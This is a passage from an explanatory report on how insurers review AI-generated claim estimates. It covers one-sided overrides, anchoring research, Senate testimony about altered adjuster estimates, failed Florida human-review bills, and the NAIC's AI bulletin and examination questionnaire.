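Imsirovic also warned about insurers that add a tool without redesigning the work around it. After a successful pilot, more people start using the tool, and the company notices only later that it never updated its procedures. An adjuster who had time to check 10 AI estimates a day during the pilot may not have time to check 60.

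### Why the direction of changes matters

Suppose every car in a group needs $5,000 of repairs. The tool estimates $5,500 for half of them and $4,500 for the other half, so its average estimate is correct. The table shows what happens if reviewers correct only some of the mistakes.

| Which estimates reviewers correct | High estimates become | Low estimates become | Average | Mean absolute error |
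|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,500 | $4,500 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Only the high ones | $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,750 | $250 |
| Only the low ones | $5,500 | $5,000 | $5,250 | $250 |
| Both | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

If the reviewers correct only the high estimates, the average is 5% too low, even though each correction is right and the mean absolute error falls by half. A manager who tracked only that error would think the reviewers were doing well. An auditor who examined only the changed files would find nothing wrong, because the underpayment is in the low estimates that nobody changed.

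This can happen without anyone intending it. At Allstate, an adjuster's authority is a preset limit based on experience and the type of claim, and estimates above it go to a reviewer before they become final (Fiato). Insurers have good reason to set these limits, because a mistake on a large claim costs more. But if the limit in this example were $5,000, reviewers would see all of the $5,500 estimates and none of the $4,500 ones, so even honest reviewers would bring the average down to $4,750. Reviewing a random sample of the estimates below the limit would reveal the problem.

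### Do experts defer to the tool?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number a person sees, wherever it came from. Either could stop an adjuster from correcting a wrong estimate, but the best experiments on them involve other professions.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts on a task that resembles photo estimating. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they did it again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. They had limited time for half of the images in each round. The model was real and made substantial mistakes on about half of the images.

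The experts' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing moved to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. The share would be higher among only the images the AI got wrong. However, experts don't always give the same answer when they repeat a task, so some of these changes might have happened without the AI.

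Researchers measure how far a person moves towards advice with a simple ratio:

weight on the advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

If an adjuster first estimates a loss at $5,000, sees the tool's figure of $4,500 and settles on $4,750, the adjuster has given the tool's figure a weight of 0.5. The pathology experts gave the AI nearly as much weight as their own first estimates. They relied on it more when they were short of time, and those with more experience relied on it less.

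Giving a tool's figure half the weight can be sensible. If the adjuster and the tool are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the average of their two figures will usually be better than either one. Averaging works less well when the tool is consistently low. If the tool is $320 too low on every claim, and adjusters who would be right on average move halfway to its figure, the average payment after review is still $160 too low.

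An experiment on property professionals found a similar amount of anchoring with no AI involved. Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, gave 170 people in Poland, 45% of them licensed valuers, the same description of a flat. For one group it ended with a proposed price of 139,000 złoty, and for the other with 295,000. The first group valued the flat at 195,882 złoty on average and the second at 267,508:

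(267,508 − 195,882) ÷ (295,000 − 139,000) ≈ 46%

The valuations therefore moved by 46% of the difference between the two proposed prices. Experience had no measurable effect on accuracy. The participants had only a short description, without a location, and nothing at stake, so the effect might be smaller in a real valuation. In an earlier American experiment, Diaz (1997) asked appraisers to value a vacant industrial site and showed some of them another expert's figure, but the figure had no significant effect.

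People can also override too much. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants often ignored an algorithm's recommended prices. It cites earlier research in which people who could adjust an algorithm's forecasts made them less accurate. It also cites a finding that one visible mistake reduces people's reliance on an algorithm far more than a similar mistake reduces their reliance on a person. An adjuster who has seen the software miss an obvious dent might start to reject good estimates.

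None of these experiments tested insurance adjusters, but they support having the adjuster record at least a rough figure before seeing the tool's, particularly on claims where a mistake would be expensive. This takes longer, so an insurer could begin with a random sample of claims and measure how much its adjusters change their figures after seeing the tool's.

### What adjusters told the Senate

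An adjuster may be unable to change a figure they know is wrong. On May 13, 2025, a US Senate subcommittee heard from two adjusters who had worked on Allstate's storm claims through a contractor, Pilot Catastrophe Services. Both said that reviewers working from photographs had told them to change their estimates.

Nick Schroeder inspected a house in Georgia after an oak tree fell on it during Hurricane Helene. Schroeder testified to being told to blame cracked floor tiles on settling and to recommend repairing part of the roof, although split rafters meant it needed replacing. Another adjuster took over the claim shortly before Schroeder finished the estimate. On a different claim, Schroeder refused to remove hail damage from an estimate and again lost the assignment.

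Some of the changes Schroeder described were much less obvious. Replacing an electric roof vent requires an electrician to disconnect it, and the estimating software adds a minimum charge for the visit. If the adjuster assigns the job to a roofer already working on the house, the software doesn't add the charge. The vent is still in the estimate, so a homeowner would probably not notice the missing charge.

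Cliff Millikan testified that reviewers regularly rejected experienced adjusters' estimates, and that anyone who resisted lost the claim to someone who would comply. The reviewers' names didn't appear on the estimates. In an April 2026 deposition, Millikan added that Allstate first reviewed the highest estimates and later reviewed all of them. Reviewing only high estimates creates the imbalance in the table above, but reviewing all of them would remove it only if reviewers were as willing to raise estimates as to lower them.

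At the hearing, Fiato denied that Allstate retaliates against adjusters or often changes their estimates, and said that corporate staff had not reviewed or altered any of Schroeder's 15 reports after Helene (Insurance Journal's *State Farm VP Apologizes to Homeowner While Allstate Gets Grilled* (2025)). Allstate had paid the Georgia homeowners about $100,000 and refused to pay at least another $100,000 for work it considered cosmetic or non-structural. Fiato replied "That's not what we do" when Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, accused the company of institutionalised fraud (InsuranceNewsNet's *Hawley grills insurance executives about cutting disaster payouts*).

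Fiato's written testimony describes some good safeguards. Adjusters are responsible for the accuracy of their estimates, and if they disagree with a reviewer, they can send more evidence or go to a supervisor. Allstate doesn't change an estimate after sending it to the customer. A separate department checks a random selection of claims and counts estimates that are too low as well as too high. Counting both is the right way to detect a one-sided review, but Fiato gave no results from these checks.

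The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The adjusters complained mainly about changes made before the customer saw the estimate, and Allstate's process permits changes at that stage. Schroeder described one case where a team lead personally approved the original findings, so going to a supervisor worked at least once. Fiato's statement about the 15 reports concerned corporate staff and might not cover reviewers at a contractor. Saved versions of each estimate would show who changed what.

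The later deposition should be read with some caution. It comes from a filing by lawyers for an Oklahoma couple suing Encompass, an Allstate company (Marr, Dulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to Supplement Record*). Encompass had argued that claims of systematic bad faith were exaggerated, speculative or fictional. Millikan now represents policyholders as a public adjuster, but was not paid to testify.

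State Farm responded very differently. Jacob Vertel, a homeowner in North Carolina, testified that the company had greatly reduced its first estimate of the damage from Helene. Michael Keating, a State Farm vice president, turned to Vertel, apologised and promised to resolve the claim. Keating (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Mr. Michael Keating* that State Farm must also avoid paying more than it owes, because overpaying raises costs for other policyholders. He is right, but paying what it owes equally requires State Farm to correct estimates that are too low.

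Both companies said that fewer than 1% of their claims from Hurricanes Helene and Milton had led to complaints. This is weak evidence that the amounts were right, because homeowners who never saw the adjuster's first estimate wouldn't know if a reviewer had lowered it. Hawley has since asked State Farm how many claims it closed without payment after storms in Missouri in May 2025 (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands State Farm Fulfill Payouts Following Last Year's Devastating Missouri Tornadoes*, 2026).

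Neither adjuster blamed AI for the changes. They described people overruling other people, and the software in the roof vent example was applying an ordinary pricing rule. Insurance Journal's account of Vertel's claim doesn't mention AI either, so the hearing isn't evidence that AI reduces payments. But an adjuster who has inspected the roof and still can't defend an estimate against a reviewer is unlikely to have much success against a tool that the reviewer prefers.

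Research on property appraisers also suggests that pressure can work in only one direction. *A Taxonomic Field Investigation into Induced Bias in Residential Real Estate Appraisals* describes an experiment by Hansz and Diaz in which appraisers who were told that a previous valuation was too high didn't change their next one, on an unrelated property, while those told that it was too low did change theirs. In another experiment, reported in *The use of a pending mortgage reference point in valuation judgment* (Hansz, 2004), appraisers given identical problems produced different values if they knew that a mortgage was pending. Lenders often want a valuation high enough to support the loan, whereas an insurer saves money when an estimate is low, so adjusters might learn to estimate low.

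### The case for trusting the software

Insurers can reasonably argue for limiting overrides because estimators disagree with each other. At the Texas trade show, 16 estimators wrote 16 different estimates for one damaged car, which suggests that the amount a driver receives depends partly on who handles the claim. Software with the same settings should produce similar estimates from similar photographs. Imsirovic listed more consistent claims handling among the possible benefits of well-governed AI.

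Consistency can be worth having even if the tool is biased. Suppose adjusters are right on average but their errors have a standard deviation of $600. The tool is $320 too low on average, with a standard deviation of only $200. A common measure of the typical error, the root mean square, combines the two:

typical error = √(average signed error² + standard deviation²)

The typical error is $600 for the adjusters and about $377 for the tool. The tool is usually closer to the right amount, although it underestimates by $320 on average and the adjusters don't. Its errors are also easier for the insurer to fix. Once the insurer finds the bias through reinspections, it can add $320 to every estimate and reduce the typical error to $200, while no single correction would make the adjusters agree with each other.

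The argument works only if the insurer looks for the bias and removes it. Otherwise, consistency means that everyone is underpaid by a similar amount. The argument also doesn't justify stopping an adjuster from adding a parking sensor to the estimate when the photographs couldn't show it.

A sensible policy would let adjusters override the tool when they have information about the particular car or house that the tool lacks. But if an adjuster thinks the labour rate is too low for the whole area, the insurer should investigate and change the setting for everyone, because individual overrides would help only the claimants whose adjusters noticed the problem.

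### Florida's attempts to require human review

Florida has come close to requiring a person to make some of these decisions. *SB 794* (Bradley, 2025), a bill that didn't become law, would have required a qualified person to review and sign off on denials. HB 527, a broader bill in the 2026 session, also covered decisions to reduce a payment. Insurers could still have used AI to recommend a reduction, but a person with the legal authority to adjust the claim would have had to make the decision.

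The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required that person to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI, check the accuracy of its output and decide that the reduction was justified. The insurer would have had to record who made the decision, when and on what basis, including any information from the AI. The state insurance regulator could have examined whether insurers complied.

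The bill's sponsor, Hillary Cassel, said that no one should have a claim denied "based solely on an automated output". A House subcommittee unanimously approved the bill in December 2025. Groups representing hospitals and doctors supported it, and insurance groups opposed it (WUSF (2025)). The business group AIF, which also opposed it, reported a favourable result on the House floor in March (*Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026)). The bill died in the Senate Rules Committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026)).

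Even if it had passed, HB 527 might have missed many low estimates because it didn't define what counts as reducing a payment. If a contractor asks for $1,445 and the insurer's software recommends $1,080, the reduction is easy to identify. But in photo estimates, the driver usually sends only photographs and the software produces the first figure. If that figure is $1,080, there is no higher figure to reduce, so the insurer could argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

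The bill required independent analysis, which was a good answer to automation bias, but it didn't require the person to do that analysis before seeing the AI's figure. Given the experiments on anchoring, the order could matter a great deal.

A 2023 Florida law, the Insurer Accountability Act, bars insurers from altering independent adjusters' estimates without disclosing the changes, whether or not AI is involved (Insurance Journal's *Some Florida Insurers Stop Altering Adjuster Reports*). In October 2024, the state added a more detailed emergency rule. Mark Vinson, an adjuster who had complained publicly about the practice, called any positive move "a good thing" (Insurance Journal's *Florida CFO Bars Insurers From Altering Adjusters' Reports Without Explanation*, 2024).

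Florida's emergency rule, *Ethical Requirements for All Adjusters and Public Adjuster Apprentices* (2024), prohibited changes to an initial estimate unless the revised version identified them, explained each one in detail and named the adjuster responsible. Adjusters also had to keep every version and give the policyholder a report of any changes to the estimating program's output. Such rules usually last no more than 90 days, but this one is a useful model because it covered the amount paid as well as denials. Its main gap is that an adjuster who accepts a low first estimate has no changes to explain.

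### An override log that an auditor could use

Imsirovic advised that insurers should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He said he would look for a pattern of evidence rather than a single document. His advice was meant for discussion and was not part of how AM Best rates insurers. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026), an account by a software vendor that attended, adds that if reviews always end in approval, reviewers may be doing little more than clicking a button.

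One good example of an adjuster changing the AI's figure is better evidence than a written policy allowing it, but an insurer with a million claims could find one even if its adjusters almost never changed anything. If the insurer had to provide a log of every review, it would be much harder to show only the favorable cases. The entries below are invented.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
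| Tool's first figure | $1,080 | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| Figure after review | $1,330 | $5,000 | $4,500 |
| Direction | Up $250 | Down $500 | No change |
| Reason | Added sensor calibration | Removed a panel that was not damaged | Agreed with the tool |
| Reviewer | Appraiser 14 | Adjuster 22 | Adjuster 22 |
| Later outcome | Repair supplement of $115 for a hidden bracket | Repaired for $5,000 | Random reinspection found $5,000 of damage |

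The log has to include reviews that changed nothing, because without the third claim, adjuster 22 would appear to have a perfect record. It should also record how long each review took, whether the reviewer saw the tool's figure first, and whether someone else asked for the change. If a manager told the adjuster to remove the panel, the log should include the manager's name.

An auditor could start by adding up the changes. Suppose that in 1,000 reviews, staff lower 120 estimates by an average of $400 and raise 40 by an average of $300. The net effect is:

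(40 × $300) − (120 × $400) = −$36,000

That is $36 less per claim. The reduction could be fair if the tool's figures were $36 too high on average. The auditor would need random reinspections to find out, and should compare the results for individual reviewers and managers as well as the total.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking. An insurer can tell which by giving reviewers old claims whose correct value it already knows from an independent inspection. Suppose it mixes 100 wrong estimates into their normal work, half $500 too high and half $500 too low. If the reviewers correct 40 of the high ones and only 15 of the low ones, they are clearly checking, but the 100 estimates are $125 too low on average after review. The insurer should then find out whether its training, targets or managers are making reviewers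 more alert to overpayments.

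## The NAIC model bulletin and the questionnaire examiners use to enforce it

Examiners can usually ask for such a log, because state regulators could inspect insurers' records long before insurers used AI. The NAIC has tried to make these inspections more consistent. Its December 2023 model bulletin describes the records an insurer using AI should have. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a questionnaire that 12 states tested in 2026, gives examiners a common set of questions. Regulators called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until mid-2026.

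### What a bulletin can do

A bulletin is a regulator's statement of how existing law applies, and it doesn't create a new offence. The NAIC (2023) opens the model bulletin it adopted on December 4 by reminding insurers that when AI makes or supports decisions that affect consumers, those decisions must comply with the same insurance laws as any others. *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI* (Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera, 2024) explains that Connecticut's version also relies on the state's existing statutes.

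If a photo tool left a broken tail lamp out of an estimate in Connecticut, the regulator would have to show that the insurer had broken a law before penalising it. One such law is the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which sets standards for investigating and settling claims. Lacking a written AI policy would probably not be an offence in itself, but it would make it harder for the insurer to show that it had tried to prevent the mistake.

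This is weaker than a new rule with its own penalties. But it means an insurer can't avoid the existing rules by blaming the software, and regulators could start using the bulletin without waiting for a legislature to pass a law.

### What insurers should have in place

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) largely follows the NAIC text. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or other output can influence decisions. It defines a predictive model as one that finds patterns in past data to predict outcomes. J.D. Power's negotiation adjustment seems to be a predictive model, because it uses past sales to predict how much buyers will pay. It is less clear whether the definitions cover an ordinary estimating platform.

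Every insurer licensed in the state should have a written programme for using AI responsibly. It should cover claims handling, payment and fraud detection, and follow each tool from its design or purchase until the insurer stops using it. Senior managers who answer to the board or one of its committees should be in charge of the programme. It should also include a way to tell affected customers that AI is in use.

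The insurer decides how strict its controls should be, based on its own assessment of the risk. It considers how badly a wrong decision could hurt a customer, how much people are involved in the final decision, and how much it relies on outside vendors. This is reasonable, since a tool that sorts incoming emails doesn't need the same testing as one that sets payments. But an insurer that believes its appraisers catch every mistake could rate its photo tool as low risk, and then do too little testing to discover the mistakes they miss.

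**Governance.** The insurer should set out who can approve a tool, who monitors it and how problems reach management. It can form a committee for this from claims, legal, data science and other departments, or use existing structures. It should also consider how independent the decision-makers are at each stage, so that the team that wants to launch a tool isn't the only one judging whether it works.

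Insurers should test for errors, unfair discrimination and "bias", a word regulators argued over in 2023. Connecticut suggests that insurers validate a model by comparing its performance on unseen data during development with its performance after launch, or by measuring it against expert review, but it accepts other methods.

Neither suggestion guarantees an accurate estimate. An expert who saw only the photographs would probably approve the $1,080 estimate for the cracked bumper. Comparing performance before and after launch shows whether a model is getting worse, but a tool that has always estimated too low will look stable if the insurer treats its past estimates as the correct answers in both periods.

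An insurer should investigate a vendor before buying its tool, to make sure that decisions based on the tool will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. The contract should include, "where appropriate and available", a right to audit the vendor or receive reports from a qualified auditor. It should also require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

The word "available" weakens this considerably. A small insurer that buys from one of the few large estimating companies may have to accept the standard contract, and AM Best's Imsirovic told regulators that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls. But an insurer can reinspect a random sample of cars and compare the results with the tool's estimates without the vendor's permission. It needs the vendor mainly to find out why an estimate was wrong and to fix the model.

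### What an examiner may ask to see

A market conduct examination is a regulator's inspection of how an insurer treats customers, including a review of claim files. When an examination concerns AI, Connecticut's regulator may ask for the written programme, evidence that the insurer follows it, and an inventory of the insurer's models. For a particular model, the regulator may also ask where the data came from, how the insurer tested the model, which thresholds it uses and whether it checked for drift. For a vendor's model, the regulator may ask for the contract, the insurer's checks on the vendor and any audits.

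Connecticut also expects insurers to be ready to provide information about "any outcomes" from their use of AI, so an examiner could ask how much a photo tool underestimates losses. But the detailed list after that phrase is almost entirely policies, contracts and test records. An insurer that has never measured its tool's average signed error could hand over everything on the list and still be unable to answer the examiner's question.

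The programme is supposed to prevent "adverse consumer outcomes", but the term covers only decisions that violate existing insurance standards. If a tool's estimates lead an insurer to underpay every claimant by $320, the insurer might argue that an honest mistake doesn't violate any such standard. It could then report no adverse consumer outcomes, even though the NAIC describes accurate decisions as one of the bulletin's aims.

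Insurers can also use methods the bulletin doesn't describe to show that they comply with the law. Connecticut states that its goal is "not to prescribe specific practices". An insurer can therefore use a better method, such as random teardowns, but the examiner has no minimum standard for testing.

### Where the bulletin applies

The model bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state's regulator issues its own version. As of May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had done so, according to the NAIC (2026). Twenty of those states acted in 2024. Delaware, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Hawaii followed in 2025, and no state joined in the first four months of 2026. Iowa, which had abstained in the committee vote over the wording, issued its version in November 2024.

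California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance rules or guidance instead of the bulletin, including Colorado's regulation on outside consumer data. That leaves 22 states with neither, according to the NAIC's list. They include Tennessee, where State Farm's valuations of about 90,000 vehicles were in dispute, and Florida, where the bill on human review failed. General insurance law still applies to AI in those states, but insurers have less guidance on which records to keep.

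The count also doesn't show that the adopted versions are identical. The NAIC notes that its map doesn't indicate whether a state's text contains every element of the model. Some regulators issued theirs under other names, such as "administrative letter" in Virginia and "technical assistance advisory" in Washington.

Connecticut's most notable addition to the NAIC text is an annual certification, as Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) points out. The first was due by September 1, 2024. An insurer that shows compliance by alternative means has to describe them. The certification gives someone at the insurer a reason to check once a year that the programme exists. But it applies only to insurers based in Connecticut, so it doesn't help Connecticut drivers whose insurers are based in other states. The certification also doesn't have to include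 accuracy figures.

Connecticut's bulletin replaced a 2022 notice on big data and discrimination. The law firm Day Pitney asked whether the change meant a softer stance on data. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) presented the bulletin as guidance on governance and stressed its commitment to innovation.

### The questionnaire, exhibit by exhibit

The bulletin describes what an examiner might request from insurers, but an examiner with no background in machine learning may not know where to start. The Supplement is meant to help. It is optional and adds to the handbooks that examiners already follow. Coverager notes that it is not a product certification, a rating system or a new law. Version 5.0, which the NAIC prepared for public comment in September 2026, has four parts.

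In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, with separate rows for claims, fraud and deciding which disaster claims to handle first. It also reports how many models directly affect consumers and how many have a material financial impact. It divides both groups into generative or agentic AI, other machine learning, and generalised linear models, a standard statistical method that insurers have long used in pricing. The examiner can request a list of the models with their uses and risk levels.

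Exhibit B covers the written programme. The insurer either answers open questions or fills in a checklist with the name and page of the relevant document. Some of the open questions concern AI that directly affects consumers. For these, the insurer should explain whether a human is in the loop, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the tool. The answer about staff cuts could help an examiner judge whether anyone still has time to check the estimates.

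The questions on testing are less demanding for purchased tools. An insurer that built its own AI must discuss whether someone independent of the developers tested it. The matching question about vendors' tools doesn't mention independence, so an insurer could answer it by describing the vendor's own tests.

**Exhibit C covers high-risk models.** The insurer itself sets the criteria for high risk. The exhibit has 15 items, including the model's version number, vendor, limitations and last test date, and whether it automates a decision, suggests an answer to a person or only provides information. The insurer also reports any regulatory action over the model, as far as the law permits.

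Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, such as aerial images, income, criminal convictions and weather, and leaves space for others. For each type a model uses, the insurer explains how the model uses it and whether it came from a vendor. The list suits pricing policies better than valuing losses. It includes image analysis and data about the vehicle, but has no row for labour rates, parts prices or advertised car prices, which determine much of a car claim's value. An examiner would have to add them under "other".

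### A photo-estimating tool on the form

Suppose an insurer buys a photo-estimating tool from a vendor. The tool produces the first estimate for minor car damage. The insurer automatically approves estimates below $1,500, and an appraiser reviews the rest. The answers below are invented, but an insurer could give them in good faith.

| Exhibit | What the insurer would write | What the examiner would still not know |
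|---|---|---|
| A | One claims system with one model that directly affects consumers. It estimates repair costs from photographs. | How many claims it priced, and how many of those nobody reviewed |
| B | The claims committee approved the tool. Appraisers review estimates of $1,500 or more, and the insurer tracks complaints. | How often appraisers change an estimate, and whether they raise or lower it |
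| C | Moderate risk. The vendor tested the model in June and found it 92% accurate. The insurer monitors it for drift. | What the vendor compared the estimates with, and whether the mistakes favour the insurer |
| D | Photographs from the driver, and data from the vehicle identification number | Which labour rate the estimate uses, and whether local shops accept it |

The examiner might not see the third row, because an insurer that rates the tool as a moderate risk could argue that Exhibit C doesn't apply. The examiner can challenge the rating by asking for the insurer's risk assessment and model list, but would need some reason to doubt the rating.

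The 92% figure could describe any of the three tools compared earlier, and the examiner couldn't tell which of them the insurer had bought.

No exhibit requires insurers to report an error rate or any figure on payments. The closest item is in Exhibit C, where examiners ask the insurer to "discuss" its testing, with accuracy listed as one of several examples. An insurer could answer with a detailed statistical report or with a paragraph describing who runs the tests.

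The Supplement also uses materiality, a concept from financial examinations. An amount is material if it is large enough to change an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. Suppose the threshold is $50 million, and the tool underpays 100,000 claims by $320 each. The total of $32 million is below the threshold, and keeping that money makes the insurer's finances look slightly stronger. The insurer should still count the tool in Exhibit A because it directly affects consumers. But several questions about vendors in Exhibit B cover only "material" AI systems, so the insurer might leave the tool out of those answers.

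The questionnaire helps regulators decide where to look, but they didn't design it to replace an examination. An examiner can then pull claim files containing the first estimate, any repair supplement and the final payment. These files would reveal many low estimates on repaired cars, but not those for drivers who took cash.

States can add their own questions, so an examiner could fill most of these gaps without waiting for the NAIC:

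- How many first estimates did the tool write last year, and how many did the insurer pay without a person reviewing them?
- What was the average signed error when someone independently reinspected a random sample, and how large were the worst errors?
- How many estimates did staff raise, how many did they lower, and by how much in total?
- How many estimates led to a repair supplement, and how many owners took cash without repairing the car?

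An insurer that already reinspects claims could probably answer these questions faster than it could describe its governance structure. If it couldn't answer the question about signed error, the examiner would learn that the insurer doesn't know whether the tool is right.

### The pilot, and the argument over it

Before testing the questionnaire, regulators issued a second version in November 2025 and spent an extended session on December 7 going through it section by section, editing on screen as people commented, according to the NAIC's minutes (2025). Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the questionnaire, and that Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, said ten insurers were due to take part in the pilot. The American Council of Life Insurers submitted a marked-up draft with its own wording, which appears in the comments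 on the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluations*.

The pilot began in March 2026 with 12 states and was due to run through September. Regulators had planned to meet monthly, according to an NAIC timeline (2026), but they met nearly every week. Some states used the questionnaire in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, while others sent it out separately. Each state could change the questions.

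This flexibility made the pilot easier to run but harder to learn from. If one state asks about claims during a full examination and another sends a short questionnaire about pricing, comparing their results won't show which questions work best. The NAIC collected feedback from insurers through a central survey, which should reveal which questions were confusing or slow to answer, but not whether the answers were true. A state could have tested that by comparing an insurer's answers about a claims tool with a sample of its claim files.

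Insurers are reasonably concerned about the workload, because a national insurer could receive different versions of the questionnaire from a dozen states, each with its own deadline. Version 5.0 lets an insurer point to answers it has already given to any state, which regulators "may" accept but don't have to. According to a summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, insurers in the pilot often received several parts at once, and future inquiries may be more limited. An examiner can now stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI.

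Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Insurers may have to disclose how their fraud models work or hand over contracts that contain a vendor's trade secrets. Under version 5.0, regulators keep the answers confidential as far as their state's law allows, and should tell the insurer which law applies. The protection could therefore differ between states, or between a formal examination and a questionnaire that a state sends separately. A central set of protections would be better for insurers.

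A claimant who suspects that a photo tool consistently estimates too low can't see what the insurer told the regulator about the tool's accuracy. There are good reasons to keep the model's design and the vendor's contract confidential, but they don't apply to the average signed error, which reveals very little about how a model works. Regulators could publish that figure for all insurers combined, or for each vendor's tool if enough insurers use it.

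### What changed in version 5.0

Some changes in version 5.0 make the questionnaire more useful for claims. Regulators now explicitly ask for a list of models, and they added questions about how the insurer makes AI recommendations explainable and how it oversees vendors' systems. They also added a definition of agentic AI. The new definition of "direct consumer impact" explicitly includes claim settlement decisions, so an insurer would struggle to argue that a photo-estimating tool is just an internal aid.

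Other changes shift the focus towards the insurer's finances. The NAIC removed the definition of "degree of potential harm to consumers", a term Connecticut's bulletin uses to decide how strict an insurer's controls should be. It added definitions of materiality and material financial impact. The questionnaire still covers consumer harm, but financial impact now has clearer thresholds. A comparable measure of consumer harm in claims might be the number of people a tool underpays by more than $100.

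The revision also explains machine learning and warns that generalised linear models can cause unfair discrimination and other harm. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes this kind of change as broadening the pilot's scope. The broader scope could matter for total-loss valuation, where the percentages come from statistical analysis of sales records. If regulators had covered only newer kinds of AI, an insurer might have left the negotiation adjustment off the form.

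The NAIC planned to take comments on version 5.0 of the questionnaire for 30 days and on version 6.0 for another 14, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the Fall National Meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. It also warned that some states might not finish the pilot by the end of September. The vote was scheduled for November 2026, but it is unclear whether regulators adopted the questionnaire then, and the final wording may differ from version 5.0.

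### The proposed vendor registry

Examining insurers one at a time is an inefficient way to check a tool that many of them share. If an update makes one vendor's estimates $60 too low, each insurer that uses the tool may see only a small change in its own claims. Twelve examiners could each ask a different insurer about the same model and all receive the same marketing material from the vendor.

The NAIC has a separate working group on third-party data and models (Mitchell Williams, 2026) and has been developing a registration framework for the vendors that supply them. A registry would give regulators a direct contact at each vendor. If it also recorded which insurers use which products, regulators could trace a faulty update to every insurer it affected.

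It is unclear whether the registry would include claims tools. Version 5.0 of the questionnaire bases its definition of a third party partly on the registration framework. The definition covers any organisation, other than the insurer, that provides services, data or other resources related to AI, which would include companies that sell photo estimates or total-loss valuations. But it doesn't determine which products those companies would have to register. A registry limited to tools for pricing and choosing customers would leave out those that calculate claim payments.

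Registration also wouldn't show that a tool is accurate. A regulator would learn more by testing every registered photo tool on the same few hundred damaged cars and comparing the estimates with independent teardown results that the vendors had never seen. Each insurer's settings can change the estimate, so the regulator would need to use the same labour rates and repair rules throughout the test. Insurers would still have to check their own versions, but they and the examiners would have a common result to start from.

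### Connecticut's proposal and California's survey

Connecticut may soon go further than its bulletin. Rodriguez describes a proposal, reported on December 4, 2026, that would require insurers to test their AI continually in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and claims, and to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions. The current bulletin already includes retesting, but only "as necessary", which lets the insurer decide when. Continual testing would be a clear improvement if insurers had to compare their estimates with independent inspections. If they could keep using their own appraisers' figures for the comparison, they might just repeat the same weak test more often.

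The power to halt an action matters most for AI agents. Suppose an insurer allows an agent to pay claims of up to $1,500, and a fault means it tries to send a driver $15,000. A good control would block the payment and alert someone. But if a photo tool prices a $1,445 repair at $1,080, the same control wouldn't catch the error, because the tool has done what the insurer authorised it to do. The insurer has to check the amount to find that mistake.

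In November 2026, California's insurance department announced a survey on how insurers use and govern AI, how it affects their operations and what role outside vendors play. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that responses are due on December 30. A public online workshop on December 15 will cover fairness, transparency, privacy, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology. The department will use the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance.

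The department had already sent more than 50 property and casualty insurers a survey about automated decision tools, including those for claims handling and fraud detection, according to JD Supra. It kept individual answers confidential but could publish combined results. In the new survey, it could ask each insurer for the total of its first photo estimates and the total it eventually paid on the same claims. Publishing the industry-wide totals would give the public its first recent measure of how far photo estimates fall short on cars that owners repair, without revealing any one company's figures.

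## Binding claims rules and enforcement in the US, the UK and the EU

The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire mostly concern how insurers manage their AI tools. Older claims laws also regulate the outcome of a claim, for example by requiring insurers to make a fair offer and support each deduction from it. These duties apply whether the insurer used an AI model, a price guide or a calculator.

### What US claims laws already require

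US states have unfair claims settlement laws, which list what an insurer may not do when handling a claim. In Washington State, an insurer may not refuse to pay without a reasonable investigation, and it must try in good faith to reach a prompt and fair settlement once its liability is reasonably clear. It also may not force policyholders into a lawsuit or an appraisal by offering "substantially less" than they eventually recover. Under that last rule, an offer like Jessica Clippinger's, which an appraisal raised from $14,490 to $18,476, would give Washington's regulator a reason to look at how the insurer had valued the car.

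In many states, a practice on the list breaks the law only if the insurer does it often enough to make it a general business practice. Washington removed similar wording in October 2026 to reinforce that any single unfair practice can violate state law, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Updates Insurance Claims Handling Rules, Sets New Deadlines* (2026).

Software can make the frequency test easier to meet where the test still applies. An adjuster's mistake may affect only one claim, but a labour rate set too low in the software affects every estimate that uses it. A regulator could therefore show a general practice from that setting and a modest sample of files. A general practice is harder to prove when a photo model misses damage only occasionally, because each file may look like an isolated error.

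### The rules for totalled cars

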